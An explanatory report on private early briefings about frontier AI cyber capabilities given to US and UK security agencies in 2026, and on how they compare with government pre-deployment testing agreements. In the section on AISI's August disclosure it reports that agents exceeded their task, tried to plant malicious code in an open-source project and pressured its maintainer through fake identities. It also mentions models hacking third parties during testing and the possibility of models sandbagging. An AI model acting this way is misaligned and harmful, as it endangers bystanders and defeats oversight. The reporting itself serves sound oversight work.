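# Early briefings on frontier AI capabilities for security agencies, and their effects on oversight

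## Frontier models and the agencies that buy, test and restrict them

AI companies sometimes tell government security agencies what an unreleased frontier model can do before they tell legislators, allied governments, rival firms or the public. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Advance knowledge can help an agency protect networks before attackers obtain a comparable model. It also leaves the agency better informed than the bodies that oversee it, and the same agency may buy, use or test the model, or delay its release. The practice drew wide attention in 2026, chiefly in the United States and Britain. Official documents establish some of the facts, but many of the arrangements are not public, and outsiders know of those largely from press reports that quote unnamed officials.

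### From training to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of data, mostly text, and then trains it further to behave as an assistant. Engineers save "snapshots", which are copies of the model at successive points in training, and keep variants for particular purposes. One variant, the "helpful only" version, has no safeguards, so testers can use it to see what the model would do for someone who had got around them. Staff then begin to use the model in their own work, and outside testers may examine it. Some developers next offer a limited preview to chosen partners before general release, when any customer can use the model. A developer may instead publish the trained parameters, which makes it an open-weight model that anyone can run and that can't be recalled.

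Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview gives dates for several of these stages. Because the model showed signs of unusually strong abilities during training, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) before letting staff use an early version widely from 24 February 2026. Outside groups, including government organisations, tested the model for risks such as cyberattack, weapons development and loss of human control. On 7 April, six weeks after staff gained wide access, Anthropic announced the model but did not release it generally. It offered the model only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic chose this restriction because of what the model could do to other people's software, although the company's safety policy did not require it.

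The developer is the first to learn what a model can do because nobody else has it. Anthropic reported using Mythos Preview heavily for coding and data generation, and a few weeks of such work by staff can reveal behaviour that a formal test would not. But even the developer has to discover these abilities, since engineers do not program them individually. The model's hacking skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article on the launch.

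Anthropic's early assessment of its model was incomplete, even though the company had full access. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites the company's admission, in its risk documents, that the most concerning behaviours emerged only in monitored internal use, after the 24-hour review. The company worried about long tasks across networked systems, which were hard to test beforehand. Anthropic also concluded that the model could not speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one, but it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

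### What a capability evaluation can show

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. Testers choose tasks with a clear condition for success, decide which tools and how much computing the model may use, run the model several times and count the successes. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes an example by the AI Security Institute, the British government's model-testing body. One of the two kinds of task it used was "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of attempts on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

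Such challenges test skills in isolation, but a real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines, so the institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

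These figures could easily be too low. The institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still rising at the cap, so an attacker with a larger budget could get a better result. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial control systems, but it got stuck on the ordinary office-network sections, so the institute learned little about its skill with industrial equipment. A month later the institute tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6. An official relying on the April result would have underrated the model by mid-May.

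The figures could also overstate the model's abilities, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. For these reasons, the AI Security Institute would not say whether the model could break into a well-defended system. Unlike weaker models, a capable model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it, or deliberately do badly. Anthropic checked Mythos Preview for both behaviours.

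Jake Taylor, who set up the US government's testing centre and now runs the company Axiomatic AI, argued in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that models' abilities are growing quickly while the capacity to check them is not. He called for public, standardised testing tools. Each capability result an agency receives covers only one version of a model, tested on one set of tasks with one computing budget. Whether the agency can question that result depends a good deal on its own staff and its other duties.

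### The agencies and their jobs

The US National Security Agency (NSA) gathers signals intelligence, breaks codes and protects national security systems, the networks that hold classified information. Since June 2026 its director has also decided, under Executive Order 14409, which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps local governments and critical infrastructure operators defend theirs. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) coordinates cyber policy from the White House.

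The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests commercial models for the Commerce Department. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also sets civilian encryption standards. The centre leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons, and works with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies on methods, according to its official NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also assesses foreign models, including GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

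The page's title reflects the centre's second change of name in under two years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the name CAISI on 3 June 2025. Carvao (2025) read this as a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". A presidential directive of 29 September 2026 then made federal agencies adopt the term "super intelligence" (The News International, *Trump's super intelligence rebrand*, 2026). The centre's agreements from earlier in 2026 carry the name CAISI.

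The US centre for AI safety is small for the work it has. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and noted that it had no permanent leader. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, also told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

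The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which evaluates the risks of advanced models for the UK government. It had early access to Mythos Preview. The law firm Stephenson Harwood pointed out that the institute had been running the same cyber tests since 2023 and could therefore compare the new model with its predecessors on equal terms, an advantage few other testers had.

### One government, several roles

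A government can deal with the same developer in at least five capacities, and in 2026 the US government dealt with Anthropic in nearly all of them.

The US government was a customer, but its agencies were divided over Anthropic. Anthropic refuses to let its models be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wants to use AI systems for "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk" and ordered military contractors to remove its software from their work for the armed forces. Other agencies were asking for Mythos Preview. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* described talks between the White House and the company, citing unnamed sources. One of them, an administration official, claimed that all the intelligence agencies used Anthropic's products. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes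 Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reported that the NSA had kept working with the company, even though the NSA is part of the Defense Department. A presidential memorandum of 5 June then directed the national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available" to their staff.

The government also tested models. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 NIST announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release.

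Government agencies that defend networks want to know about software flaws early enough to fix them. They include CISA and civilian departments such as Energy and Treasury, which look after the electric grid and the financial system. Agencies that use offensive tools may want the same flaws for breaking into other countries' systems, and a flaw loses its value for that purpose once someone repairs it. The NSA has both defensive and offensive duties. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, notes that early access under the June order would give agencies time to probe models for offensive as well as defensive uses.

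The agencies' remaining role is to control exports. Governments have long restricted foreign sales of technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as lasers and sensors, and they coordinate those restrictions through the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Congressional Research Service saw a similarity between these controls and the June order's treatment of advanced AI. The Commerce Department administers most of these controls in the United States, so it can both test a model through CAISI and restrict its sale abroad. In one case the government has already gone beyond testing and persuasion. The Congressional Research Service recorded that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

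### The reporting rules of 2023 to 2025

For a little over a year, US developers of the largest models had a legal duty to tell the government about them. This duty grew out of voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies made in July 2023, under President Joe Biden. The commitments included testing models before release and sharing information about risks with the government. A company that broke them faced embarrassment but no specific penalty.

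Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers of the most powerful models had to report their training plans, how they protected the trained parameters from theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Until officials set another threshold, the requirement covered general models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The reports went to the government, not the public, so the order did little for outsiders directly. But it applied the same rule to every developer above the threshold, regardless of the company's willingness to share information or its political connections in Washington.

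President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The government's testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remained in effect because they were voluntary, and CAISI later renegotiated them. At the federal level, disclosure before release again depended largely on what each developer agreed to.

### The cyber capabilities of 2026

That arrangement came under strain when models became good at breaking into computers. In its own tests, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which are unknown to a program's makers, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. One flaw in the OpenBSD operating system had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash machines remotely. The model also combined several Linux bugs to take complete control of a computer. Developers fixed the flaws in both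 systems, but 99% of the thousands of serious flaws it had found were still unpatched at the time of the announcement, which gave Anthropic a strong reason not to publish the details. Insurance Journal reported that by early June Anthropic had counted 6,202 flaws of high or critical severity in open-source software alone and was extending access to the model to 150 more organisations.

Disclosures over the summer showed that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked third parties during testing. The hacks were accidental, but they meant that testing unreleased models could endanger bystanders as well as protect them. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House settled its voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in early August, weeks after rogue agents had breached companies.

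By the end of the year, concern had spread from software to the mathematics of encryption. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand future quantum computers. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that independent cryptographers thought the method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical.

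Two days later the NSA, CISA and ONCD published a joint statement saying that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use, but that there was no immediate and widespread threat. The NSA separately urged the owners of national security systems to move to post-quantum encryption faster. It named neither the companies nor the algorithms. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, could not establish whether the warning referred to Anthropic's published work. They noticed that the NSA's guidance left the standards in question unchanged, which suggests that at least some of the agencies' concern was about something else. On 6 December CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reported a joint statement in which the two companies also played down any immediate danger but recommended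 a faster transition.

NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, had by then issued a single statement without technical details. Soghoian (2026) found in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the most useful technical information was coming from the NSA, which much of the cryptographic community regards as a malicious actor.

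## What counts as a privileged early briefing

Companies and reporters use the word "briefing" for anything from a phone call with a cabinet secretary to months of joint work on a model. A narrower meaning makes it easier to tell when an agency has gained knowledge that its overseers lack. On this working definition, a developer gives a privileged briefing when five conditions hold:

1. The information concerns what a model can do.
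2. The information is not public.
3. The recipient is a state body that has a use for the information or power over the developer.
4. Others with a stake in the matter, such as legislators, rival firms or the public, learn it later.
5. The recipient has to keep it confidential.

### What each condition rules out

Talks about a company's finances or data centre plans may give an agency valuable information, but they belong to ordinary lobbying and procurement because the agency learns nothing about how much damage a model could do. Weaknesses also count as capability information. For example, an agency that learns a model's safeguards are easy to get around also learns what the model could do for a criminal.

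A briefing that repeats public information gives an agency at most a convenient summary. Briefings are harder to classify when only part of their content is public. Newspapers may know that a model is good at hacking, while only the agency knows which systems it broke into, how often and at what cost. Information can also be less exclusive than its holder believes. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) described research by the security firm AISLE suggesting that free, openly available models could have detected several of the flaws that Anthropic had publicised. But AISLE had shown those models the faulty stretches of code, whereas Mythos Preview had to find them among millions of lines, which an executive at another security firm, Gray Swan, considered the difficult part.

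The definition excludes private recipients. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, and the companies in it learned a good deal before their competitors did. That may distort a market, but a participant such as Cisco cannot write an export rule or delay a rival's model. A state agency that can use the information, for instance to break into foreign networks, has a reason to keep it secret. A developer has a reason to choose its words carefully when it briefs an agency with power over it. Both reasons apply to briefings for the NSA, which can use the information and has power over the developer.

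An early briefing gives some recipients information before others get it, which distinguishes it from both publication to everyone at once and permanent secrecy. Critics complained of permanent secrecy at the security firm VUPEN, which normally revealed the software flaws it found only to its customers. With AI models, the head start tends to end whatever the developer does, because other companies catch up. In Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that probes its models for dangers, expected competitors to match Mythos Preview in six to 18 months. Associated Press (2026) reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said rivals would need only a few months and Chinese open-weight models would follow a year to 18 months later.

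Without a duty of confidentiality, officials could tell a legislative committee about the briefing the same day. The source of the duty matters because it determines who can lift it. A developer can waive a non-disclosure agreement but cannot declassify a document, so once an agency has copied the developer's figures into a classified assessment, the developer's consent is no longer enough for anyone else to see that assessment.

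### Sales pitches, reports and filings

The definition leaves motive aside because a sales demonstration may use the same slides as a briefing, and motives are hard to separate. One administration official, speaking anonymously to Axios, accused Anthropic of "fear tactics" and of using Mythos Preview "to find friendly ears in the government". The official was not neutral, given the administration's quarrel with the company, but the suspicion is reasonable because the hacking ability that makes a model dangerous is also its selling point. A listener can learn more by asking how many attempts each success took, where the model failed and which safeguards did not work, all of which a salesperson could leave out.

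Early access gives an agency the model itself, so its staff can run their own tests and use it in their own work. An agency that receives only a briefing must trust the developer's account or ask for more.

A vulnerability report describes one flaw in one product, usually to the product's maker, and loses most of its importance once users install the fix. Anthropic sent such reports to software maintainers while it was briefing officials on the model's general ability to find flaws. For many unpatched flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a text. The hash does not reveal the flaw, but anyone who later receives the full text can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had written the text by the time it published the hash.

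An incident report can also be a privileged briefing if only a security agency receives it, because an account of what a model did is evidence of what it can do. In late 2025 Anthropic publicly disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI agents against about 30 targets and had left 80 to 90% of the tactical work to the AI. The disclosure would have been a privileged briefing if Anthropic had given it only to the NSA.

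Statutory filings are hard to classify because they can meet all five conditions. The reports that developers owed the US government under Biden's 2023 order, for example, contained test results and went to officials in confidence. But a filing rule fixes who must report, to whom, when and on what, while a developer giving a briefing decides all of this itself and can stop. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, made a related point to Nolan about Mythos Preview, saying that the public was relying on the judgment of a few private actors who do not answer to it. The term "privileged briefing" is best kept for disclosures that the developer makes by choice.

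### The briefing on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's talks with US officials began before the public learned their outline in April 2026. On 29 March, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company was privately warning top officials that an unreleased model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) confirmed "ongoing discussions" with US officials about its offensive and defensive cyber capabilities. In Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic's Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026), a company official said that Anthropic had briefed senior officials across the government on the model's "full capabilities" before any external release. Some Glasswing partners had already been using the model for several weeks by 7 April. If the official was counting their access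 as an external release, the briefings had started by about mid-March, when hardly anyone outside the company had used the model.

Anthropic named two of the bodies it briefed, CISA and CAISI. It told Axios that it had also briefed "a broader array of actors", but would not say whether the Pentagon was among them. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that the company also offered to help the government evaluate the model. Platformer could not establish whether officials had accepted.

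Almost all of this account comes from Anthropic, much of it from staff whom the reporters did not name. CISA and the Commerce Department did not respond to Axios' questions, and neither Anthropic nor the agencies have published any slides or notes. Anthropic also could not have briefed the agencies on the model's "full capabilities", because it was still discovering internally what the model would do.

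At a conference in the week after the launch, Clark gave the company's reason for briefing officials. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) quotes him as saying "The government has to know about this stuff", because private firms were building things that affect national security. He promised to brief officials on the next models as well, and OpenAI later previewed GPT-5.6 to officials. When Clark spoke, Anthropic was suing the Pentagon over its "supply chain risk" label while confiding in other parts of the government. Clark's reason may well be sincere, but a company that needed allies in Washington would give the same one.

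The briefing clearly concerned capability. CISA had a use for the information, and the Commerce Department had power over the company through its export controls.

How much of the information was non-public depends on when officials received it. In late March, a misconfigured publishing system exposed a draft blog post in which Anthropic called the model far ahead of any other in cyber capabilities. Officials who heard from the company before the leak knew something the public did not, while those who heard afterwards knew only more of the details.

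Officials learned about Mythos Preview before the public and some other groups, but some private firms, including the Glasswing partners, learned almost as early. About a week before the launch, the heads of xAI, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft joined Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a call with Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* cites a CNBC report, whose two anonymous sources said that the participants discussed the security of language models and how to respond if models came to favour attackers. It is not known what Anthropic's rivals heard about Mythos Preview itself. Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, then called in the heads of the largest US banks to warn them about the model, so officials with early knowledge were by then choosing who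 else to warn.

Confidentiality is the condition with the least evidence. Anthropic bound the organisations in Glasswing to confidentiality, but Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone's on notice*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company later relaxed its rules so that participants could share findings with other security teams, regulators and the public. No comparable document shows what the officials agreed to, although US law makes it a crime regardless for federal employees to reveal companies' trade secrets without authority. Confidentiality was not complete, since Axios' March story drew on conversations with "top AI and government officials".

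### The NSA gets the model

Within two weeks of the announcement, the agencies that had been told about the model and those that could use it were visibly different groups. CISA, which Anthropic had briefed, did not have the model, two sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on 21 April. CAISI was reportedly testing it. The NSA was using it, though Anthropic had never named the NSA among the bodies it briefed. An earlier story, Axios' *Scoop* on the NSA, also relied on two unnamed sources, one of whom said that use was spreading within the Defense Department. Anthropic had given the model to about 40 organisations but named only 12, and one source said the NSA was among the others. The NSA's British counterparts said openly that they had access through the AI Security Institute.

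Axios could not find out what the NSA was doing with the model, though most other organisations were scanning their own systems for weaknesses. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026) summarised an early June Financial Times report that the agency was using the model for offensive cyber operations, and that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help it adapt the model. The newspaper's sources expected the model to be useful for getting into Chinese or Iranian networks, but did not know whether the engineers took part in live operations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* added that the Pentagon's ban on Anthropic did not cover the NSA's supply. None of these claims rests on a published document. If the report is right, a separate "briefing" is no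 longer a very useful concept for the NSA, because engineers who sit beside the agency's analysts pass on knowledge of the model every working day.

The defensive use has better support, though the most famous account of it is unreliable. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a public hearing of the Banking Committee that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and gave General Joshua Rudd, the NSA's director, as his source. A US official later confirmed to the Associated Press that an Anthropic model had found weaknesses in classified systems (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) noted that agencies were running authorised tests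 on their own networks, and that the official spoke of finding flaws within hours but did not say that the model had exploited them as fast. The Economist's defence editor wrote that another official thought Warner had misunderstood Rudd.

The NSA's access then proved fragile. In June the administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company complied by switching them off for every customer. Two unnamed people said in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) that some NSA analysts lost Mythos 5 as a result, though one of them thought the agency could still use earlier versions. The official whom The Economist's editor cited said the red teams lost access because their authority to use the model had come through Project Glasswing, a company's programme. The Next Web, however,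 wrote that the NSA still had permission to use Mythos on classified networks. Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that by 27 June selected organisations were getting Mythos back with the government's permission.

CISA eventually obtained Mythos Preview, but even then an official told Defense One (2026) that the Office of the National Cyber Director had set no clear parameters for its use. Technology leaders elsewhere in the government complained privately that the office had not explained how to scan for flaws with the model. Knowing about the model's abilities since the spring had not prepared CISA to use them.

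### Older cases of early knowledge

Governments and technology companies had faced similar problems over software flaws. In June 2013 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft told US intelligence agencies about bugs in its products before it released fixes. The agencies could use the notices to protect government computers or to enter the computers of terrorists and military opponents. In *The US Uses Vulnerability Data for Offensive Purposes*, Schneier quoted the report's claim that Microsoft did not ask how the agencies used the notices, and that officials could not have told it. Microsoft said it aimed to give agencies "an early start" on protecting their systems, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Gives Vulnerability Data To US Intelligence Before The Public*. In *Microsoft denies aiding the government hacking programs*, TimW (2013) reported that the company denied helping government hackers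 and said it ran several disclosure programmes, some with government participants.

Microsoft was one of many companies that shared such information with the US government. Help Net Security's *U.S. tech companies sharing bug info with U.S. govt before releasing fixes* described a large group of "trusted partners" that volunteered flaws and equipment specifications and received information about threats in return. (In Executive Order 14409, the same phrase means organisations that receive a model early.) Microsoft's notices fit the definition except that they concerned defects in a product. An agency's lead on a single bug ends when users install the patch, but no patch removes a model's general skill at finding bugs. A capability briefing therefore stays useful for longer than a bug report, although it is vaguer. In both cases, the company has little control over whether the agency uses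 the information for defence or attack.

Intel warned selected business partners about the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws before it told the US government. The flaws could let one program read another's data. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told Intel about them in mid-2017, and the partners Intel then warned included the Chinese firms Lenovo and Alibaba. Intel did not tell US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, until 3 January 2018, after the press had the story. In letters to Congress reported by Reuters (2018), Intel said it had not told the government earlier because hackers had not exploited the flaws. A company representative also told Digital Trends that Intel had planned to brief the government before a public announcement on 9 January, but the news leaked first.

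No state body received an official warning, so the case falls outside the definition. A government may still have learned early. PubKGroup called it "a near certainty" that the Chinese authorities heard of the flaws through the Chinese firms, although this is a judgement, not a documented transfer. Most of the companies that House members questioned said non-disclosure terms had kept them from telling the US government. In a letter to the House committee chairmen, Intel defended its conduct as "responsible disclosure", the industry's custom of limiting knowledge of a flaw while engineers work on a fix. The custom was designed to keep attackers from learning of flaws, but it let the company decide whom to tell, and the company chose the firms it needed for the repair.

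China does not let companies choose whether to report security flaws to the government. Under regulations in force since September 2021, makers of network products must report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about it. The ministry passes the reports to the national computer emergency team and to a notification centre under the police ministry. The rules also forbid anyone to give undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. The state therefore often knows of a flaw before a fix exists, while foreign users do not. These reports differ from privileged briefings in that the law requires them and they cover defects rather than capabilities. Outsiders know that the reports exist, who must send them and how soon because the government published the rule, whereas Americans learned of Microsoft's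 notices from Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

### The same slides for three audiences

Suppose a developer has prepared 20 slides on an unreleased model. The slides give the model's success rate in attacks on simulated networks and describe several serious flaws it has found in common software. The effect on oversight depends on who sees the slides.

If only a signals agency is briefed, it can start checking its own networks that day, and its experts can judge the claims better than almost anyone else in government. It can also start deciding which flaws to keep for use abroad. Legislators then learn what the agency chooses to tell them, when it chooses and at the classification level it sets. Warner's remark shows how poorly this can work. He sat on the committee that oversees the NSA and had heard from its director in person, yet he may have misunderstood the result, and the public argued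 for two weeks over one sentence. He was using the episode to argue for requiring the government to evaluate frontier models before release, so a possible misunderstanding had entered a debate about legislation.

A civilian testing institute doesn't break into foreign networks, so it has less reason for secrecy. It can publish its findings, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with its own Mythos Preview results, and its director can testify in public. But briefing slides contain only the developer's numbers, and the institute needs the model to check them. If access depends on the developer's goodwill, an institute that publishes embarrassing results could lose access to the next model. The slides may also reach intelligence agencies. CAISI, for example, works with them on test methods. A legislator who believed that only civilians had seen the information could be wrong within a week.

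A parliamentary committee can question the developer and change the law, but it can't repair a power company's network or rerun a test, and it usually has few staff who could spot a flattering choice of benchmark. A developer that wants a particular bill to pass or fail would be briefing the people who vote on it, with no expert present to disagree. The agencies that could act on the flaws would not know about them, which was the complaint against Intel.

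If the agency, the committee and the institute all receive the slides on the same day, the committee knows what the agency knew and when. It can then ask why hospitals got no warning for a month, or whether the agency kept a flaw for its own use. The institute can tell the committee which of the developer's figures its tests support. Briefing all three increases the risk of leaks, but the developer could reduce that risk by leaving out the technical details of unpatched flaws. Legislators need to know how many flaws there are and how serious they are, but not how to exploit them.

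Even if the committee and the agency knew the same things on the first day, the agency would soon know more. Its analysts would ask follow-up questions, request the model and perhaps bring in the developer's engineers, while the committee would have only the original 20 slides. To keep up, the committee would need a right to later versions of the briefing and a log of the developer's other contacts with the agency. The developer could also publish a hash of every document it gave the agency, as Anthropic did for unpatched flaws. The committee could then check that its own copies were identical and count the documents it had not received. It would have to rely on the log for conversations, which leave no file to hash.

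## How pre-deployment testing agreements differ from briefings

Under a pre-deployment testing agreement, a developer lets an outside body examine a model before release. CAISI does this for the US government and AISI for the UK government. Both depend on the developer's consent, as does an agency that receives a briefing. But once they have the model, they can test it on tasks the developer did not choose and compare the results with the developer's own figures.

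### From signature to results

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced the first two US agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding, which records what the parties intend to do. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda provided for access to each company's major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. They were not legally binding, as Jackson reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), so a company that stopped supplying models would presumably have faced no penalty.

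CAISI later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Commerce Secretary's instructions and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It announced the new terms on 5 May 2026, alongside its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. NIST's two announcements only summarise the agreements and omit how long CAISI has with a model before release, what it may publish and who can end the arrangement. AISI also receives models under voluntary agreements with the major laboratories, as Country News reported.

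After signing an agreement, the developer has to supply a version of the model suitable for testing. The customer version has filters that block dangerous requests, so a tester with only that version can't tell whether the model lacks an ability or the filters are blocking it. NIST noted that developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. AISI can switch off a developer's cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block hacking.

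Under a testing agreement, the tester decides what to measure. AISI uses its own simulated networks, regardless of which benchmarks a developer advertises. CAISI can bring in evaluators from other parts of the government, who also give it feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists from several agencies. But the developer decides which version of the model to hand over and when. AISI's results for Mythos Preview changed a good deal between April and May because the institute had received a newer version.

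The developer also gets feedback from the test. Under the 2024 memoranda, the US institute planned to suggest safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic, working closely with its British counterpart. The 2026 agreements likewise aim at "voluntary product improvements". A developer that receives a worrying result can therefore fix the problem, fix part of it or release the model anyway.

Finally, someone has to decide whether to publish the results. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST's announcement gives the total but doesn't name the models. If a developer never releases one of the unreleased models, CAISI may hold the only government assessment of it, and the public may never learn that the model existed. AISI was more open about Mythos Preview, publishing the model's success rates and a description of the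 tasks.

### AISI's disclosure of August 2026

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that went wrong. In July 2026, the institute tested seven models on two simulated networks, one new and one it already used, to compare the networks. In each of the 122 runs, an AI agent (a model that works through many steps on its own) tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35 and the other five models for 44. AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and gave the agents access to the open internet, because a capable human attacker would also have that access.

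On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving a test system. Staff stopped the evaluation within an hour and then reviewed all 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only the vigilance of individual people had prevented it.

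Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%), with both of its actions occurring in that run. These percentages can't be treated as failure rates because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. AISI had also misconfigured the instructions in some runs, which led the agent to work from the false premise that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. That explains only part of the behaviour, since agents acted the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

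Before AISI published its account in August, it told GitHub, where the agents had acted, and contacted others who were affected. It also announced plans for an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In the report, AISI named both models and their developers and acknowledged its own mistakes. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

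AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute had resumed most of its evaluations after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and changing its test design. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, helped with the work. Three weeks later, AISI (2026) published a further study of why Mythos 5 had exceeded the limits of its task, and Anthropic did its own analysis.

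The disclosure shows that a state tester can publish findings that embarrass both itself and the companies that supply its models. An official who learned the same facts in a privileged briefing would have had to keep them confidential. Still, AISI might not have been able to keep this incident quiet. The agents left traces on a public platform, where a maintainer challenged the code, and another member of the public opened it in an isolated environment because it looked suspicious. If a dangerous result never left AISI's own network, there would be no outside witnesses, and the institute could much more easily stay silent about it.

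### The two arrangements compared

A briefing and a testing agreement differ most in who controls the questions and whether anyone can check the answers.

| | Privileged briefing | Government testing agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the questions? | The developer, although officials can ask for more | The tester, within the access that the developer grants |
| Can the recipient check the claims? | Only if it also obtains the model | Yes, for the version it receives |
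| Who sees the results? | The agency, and anyone it is free to tell | The tester and the developer, and at CAISI sometimes evaluators from other agencies |
| Who may publish? | The developer, while the recipient must keep the information confidential | AISI has published detailed results, but NIST's announcements do not set out CAISI's rights |
| Who may delay release? | The developer, or an agency with separate powers over it | The developer, since NIST's announcements mention no veto for CAISI |
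| Is the recipient also a buyer? | Sometimes: the NSA uses Anthropic's models | Testing is the main job of CAISI and AISI, but agencies that join in may also be customers |

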